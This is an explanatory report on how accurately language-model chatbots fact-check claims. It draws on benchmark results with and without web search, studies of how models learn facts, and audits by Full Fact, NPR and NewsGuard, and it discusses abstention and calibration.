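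Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks concern claims that are acceptable as they stand. Language models therefore correct some of the false claims, and the corrected versions replace the originals so that half of the test claims are acceptable.

The main measure is *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between a model's score and the correct one. If the correct score is +1, an answer of −1 has a squared error of 4, while an answer of 0, meaning "not enough information", has a squared error of 1.

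Rothermel and colleagues first tested models without search on 100 claims from each quarter since 2020. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before a model's training cutoff to above 0.8 on later ones. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Error also rose on claims without images or videos, so the growing share of videos doesn't explain the increase.

They interpret the rise as evidence that models memorise claims and verdicts. However, a model trained only on ordinary news, with no fact-checks, would also have more information about events before its cutoff. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a score on older claims overstates how well a model without search will perform on new ones.

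### What search adds

The next test used claims from the first quarter of 2026, after every model's training cutoff. Rothermel and colleagues ran each model with and without web search and excluded evidence published after the claim. In the table, a verdict counts as correct if the model's score falls in the correct third of the scale.

| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Correct without search | Correct with search |
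|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.887 | 0.318 | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.675 | 0.360 | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 44.2% | 50.2% |

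Web search more than halved the error of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, but hardly changed that of the two weakest. Access to current evidence therefore helps only if the model can find the right pages and use them. Some of the gain may come from pages that changed after the claim appeared, since date filters often fail to exclude them.

Claude's error of 0.183 is what it would get by completely reversing one verdict in 22 and getting the rest exactly right. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking, and no model's error was that low. Newer models have replaced most of those they tested, so the best current model may have a lower error.

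The results support the idea that broad training can replace specialised systems. DEFAME, a system designed for fact-checking, had an error of 0.282 when it used Claude Opus 4.6 as its language model, compared with 0.183 for Claude with an ordinary search tool. Loki, another specialised system, had an error of 1.638 with the same model. Its error was 3.195 on acceptable claims and only 0.080 on the others, so it must have rejected almost every claim.

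Many of the general models were also biased toward rating claims as false, though less strongly. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 1.210 on acceptable claims and 0.049 on the rest. With search, the gap narrowed, with errors of 0.643 and 0.132. A model can evidently have this bias without having trained mainly on one dataset of mostly false claims. The bias would do little harm on an ordinary collection of fact-checks, but it is more harmful when half the claims are acceptable.

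The corrected claims may add to the problem because each is an edited version of a false rumour, and a model that recognises the rumour may miss the correction. Qwen3-8B similarly missed changed numbers after training on unedited claims. With search, Claude had no such imbalance. Its error was 0.161 on acceptable claims and 0.202 on the others.

### How much a model must read before it can verify a fact

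Without search, a model can check a claim only if it learned enough about the subject in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this knowledge develops. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and wrote ten training sentences about each. They trained eight open models, each with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. Throughout training, they tested whether a model could produce the answer, accept it when proposed, and reject a wrong alternative.

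In the study, all the models learned to verify facts before they could produce them. At an intermediate stage, a model could often tell whether a proposed cure was right but could almost never name the cure. The number of exposures at which this happens depends on the model. Larger models generally needed fewer passes through the data, and one of the smallest never became fully as good at producing facts as at verifying them.

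Davidson and colleagues looked for the same stages in commercial models, using stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When a fact had little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify it. With more coverage they could verify it, and with still more they could do both. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

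A new rumour belongs to the first stage, since a model's training data contains little or nothing about it. Broad training helps with claims about well-documented subjects, but it can't supply facts that nobody had written down before the training cutoff.

Facts that change cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues switched the training sentences to a new answer, the models soon stopped producing the old one but still accepted it as correct, alongside the new one. Such a model might accept both "Halep has never won Wimbledon" and "Halep won Wimbledon in 2019". None of the training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong, and news reports often leave this out too.

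Commercial models showed a weaker version of this confusion on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs. They were less likely to reject a false claim about which song held a given position when the claim named the previous or following week's song than when it named a random song from the top ten.

The study also found a bias towards accepting statements, but not in every model. Smaller versions of commercial models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones. More reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements, but reduced the bias in Gemini 3. On the basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was instead better at rejecting false scores than at accepting true ones.

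The lean towards "false" that Rothermel and colleagues found is compatible with these results. Their claims came from fact-checks of online rumours, while Davidson and colleagues asked about sports results, prices and songs. Models may be more likely to label a claim false if it sounds like a rumour. If so, the direction of the bias depends on the claim, and users can't correct for it by adjusting a model's answers by a fixed amount.

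Davidson and colleagues did not test web search. They note that it can avoid some of these problems, but that a model still has to judge which retrieved statements are correct.

### Chatbots and current rumours

Chatbots with search are good at answering questions about the day's news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which six commercial chatbots answered 150 multiple-choice questions a day about that day's BBC reports. The best three answered 94% to 96% correctly. Average accuracy was about 90% for five of the six regional news services but only 79.3% for the Hindi service.

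For each question, the BBC had published an article containing the answer. A fact-checker often has to judge a rumour before any reliable article about it exists, so these scores are weak evidence of how chatbots handle rumours.

From February 2026, journalists at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about the claims they were checking, just before publishing their articles. They phrased each question neutrally, as a reader might, and asked it again after publication. In five months, they identified 39 major errors.

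The list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after it, and some entries cover several models. Of the first 33, 27 concern images or videos. One was a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. xAI's chatbot Grok misidentified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, while ChatGPT matched it to a 2024 fire in a Tel Aviv apartment building.

Publishing a fact-check often helped. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself afterwards. However, the list shows five cases in which at least one model repeated an earlier mistake, including two Gemini models that still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. In a sixth case, Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani but made a new error by denying that he was mayor of New York. It may have relied on training data from before he took office.

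These corrections show that the models could find or use an existing fact-check, but not that they could have reached the same verdict without one. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar dependence when models checked PolitiFact claims. Models relying on memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 in macro-F1, reasoning added only 0.06, and web search was not enough to make them reliable. They did far better when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

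For a separate project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes gave old policies or figures as current, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

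NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked a neutral question about each story and a leading one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the false assumption about the monastery.

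### Why the results differ

| | Full Fact's trial | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, through developer interfaces | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude |
| Subject | Claims under review, with most errors on images or videos | 15 foreign propaganda stories |
| Timing | Just before a fact-check and again afterwards | July 2026, up to about seven months after a story appeared |
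| Questions | Neutral | Half neutral, half leading |
| Result | 39 major errors, from an unstated number of questions | About 75% of answers debunked the story |

Full Fact's trial reports 33 questions with errors but not how many questions the journalists asked, so it doesn't give an error rate. NPR gives a rate, but its 180 answers concern only 15 stories, so a few unusually easy or difficult stories could change the result considerably.

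Timing probably explains part of the contrast. By July, news organisations and fact-checkers had had time to cover many of the propaganda stories, so a search could find rebuttals. Morgan Wack, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that chatbots make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A claim that Full Fact was about to debunk is more likely to be in that situation.

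The type of material matters too. A chatbot can check a story about a monastery by reading news reports, but identifying the location of a fire may require comparing video frames. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The models may have assessed some pictures without seeing them. The objection is reasonable if the trial is treated as a test of visual skill, but a system that can't open a link should decline to identify the picture.

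Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that the consumer version of Gemini consistently debunked the same claims. However, Google ran this check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when Full Fact's articles could already have been online. The check therefore does not show how Gemini would have answered beforehand.

The scoring also affects how good the results sound. NPR's 75% success rate means a quarter of answers failed to debunk a false story. That is close to the failure rate in NewsGuard's audits. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the false story at the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It classified answers that mixed right and wrong information as "muddled". One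 such answer, from Meta AI, repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots completely failed less often than the searches did, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. A user might therefore do better with a chatbot than with a page of links, even if the chatbot is too unreliable to replace a fact-checker.

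### The same claim asked in different ways

A model with web search may still reach a different verdict when someone rewords a claim, because the new wording may bring up different pages. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 tools on ten false claims. The tools repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems the tools rely on. A false claim is still false in translation, so at least some of the extra errors in Mandarin resemble the retrieval failures that rewording causes within one language.

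Answers can vary within one language too. In its daily test of 22 questions, Full Fact scored chatbots on whether they gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. It found a handful of clear failures. The criterion covers both repeated and reworded questions, so rewording may not explain all of them.

A model can also contradict itself when people ask about competing versions of the same fact. Davidson and colleagues consider two people who ask GPT-5.4, without search, to check different scores for a 2013 basketball game, one right and one wrong. The model would accept only the right score 70% of the time, both scores 10% of the time, and neither score 17.6% of the time.

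### Knowing when not to answer

A system can avoid some errors by declining to give a verdict, which is called *abstention*. Two figures then describe its performance. *Coverage* is the share of claims it answers, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are correct. A system that answers 600 of 1,000 claims and gets 570 right has a selective accuracy of 95%, but it has correctly checked only 57% of all the claims.

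NewsGuard's audits show how misleading one figure can be. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises the company's audit of August 2025, which covered ten chatbots:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Spread the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Remaining answers | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

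The share of responses that spread false claims almost doubled, but the share that answered without spreading them also rose. If the chatbots had answered every question, with the same error rate as on those they answered in 2024, they would have spread false claims 26% of the time. Answering more questions therefore accounts for about half of the increase in false claims, assuming the questions were equally difficult in both years.

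Other audits count abstention as a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the difference came from refusals to discuss subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. These refusals leave the user without an answer but don't mislead them as a false verdict would. They also have little to do with uncertainty, so they don't show that a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

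Two models that answer the same number of questions correctly can differ greatly in reliability if one guesses more often. Suppose each answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first model guesses wrongly on 20 and the second on 2, and they decline the rest. The first model therefore answers 80% of the questions (its coverage) and gets 75% of those right (its selective accuracy), compared with 62% and about 97% for the second.

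The VERITAS scoring rule rewards a model for abstaining when it is unsure. If a claim has a probability p of being acceptable, and the correct score is +1 or −1, the expected squared error is

answering +1: 4(1 − p)

answering 0: 1

A confident "acceptable" is therefore better than "not enough information" only if the model is more than 75% sure. If the model's confidence is p, the ideal score is 2p − 1, so a model that is 60% sure should give 0.2.

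This explains an odd result in the test without search. Gemini 3 Flash placed 81.4% of claims in the correct third of the scale and Claude Opus 4.6 only 62.2%, yet Claude had the lower squared error (0.453). If all of Claude's misses had been complete reversals, its squared error would have been about 1.5, so most of them must have been uncertain scores or mild mistakes, while Gemini's misses were more often confidently wrong. Gemini did better on average absolute error (0.409 against 0.471), which penalises large mistakes less heavily.

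A model needs accurate confidence scores to abstain at the right time. It is *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Developers can measure this on claims with known answers and adjust the scores to match the model's actual accuracy. But those claims are usually old, and the adjustment may fail on new ones.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of its verdicts on a set of old claims. It remembers the facts behind 80% of the claims and gets 98% of these right. It guesses the other 20% from their wording or subject and gets 58% right. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, so it appears perfectly calibrated. If it has to guess on every new claim but still gives 90% confidence, only 58% of those verdicts will be correct. A newsroom that published every verdict with at least 90% confidence would then publish far more errors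 than it expected from testing the model on old claims.

Search can reduce this problem by giving the model evidence to use instead of its memory. A search often finds a fact-check of an old false claim, but if the claim is new, it may find only pages that repeat the rumour. A model that treats agreement between pages as a sign of truth will then be confident in the wrong verdict.

A newsroom can test for this with claims its staff have checked in the past few weeks, hiding its own articles and any later coverage from the search. The test needs a fairly large number of claims, because if a system answers 100 and gets 90 right, chance alone could easily make the accuracy estimate six percentage points too high or too low.
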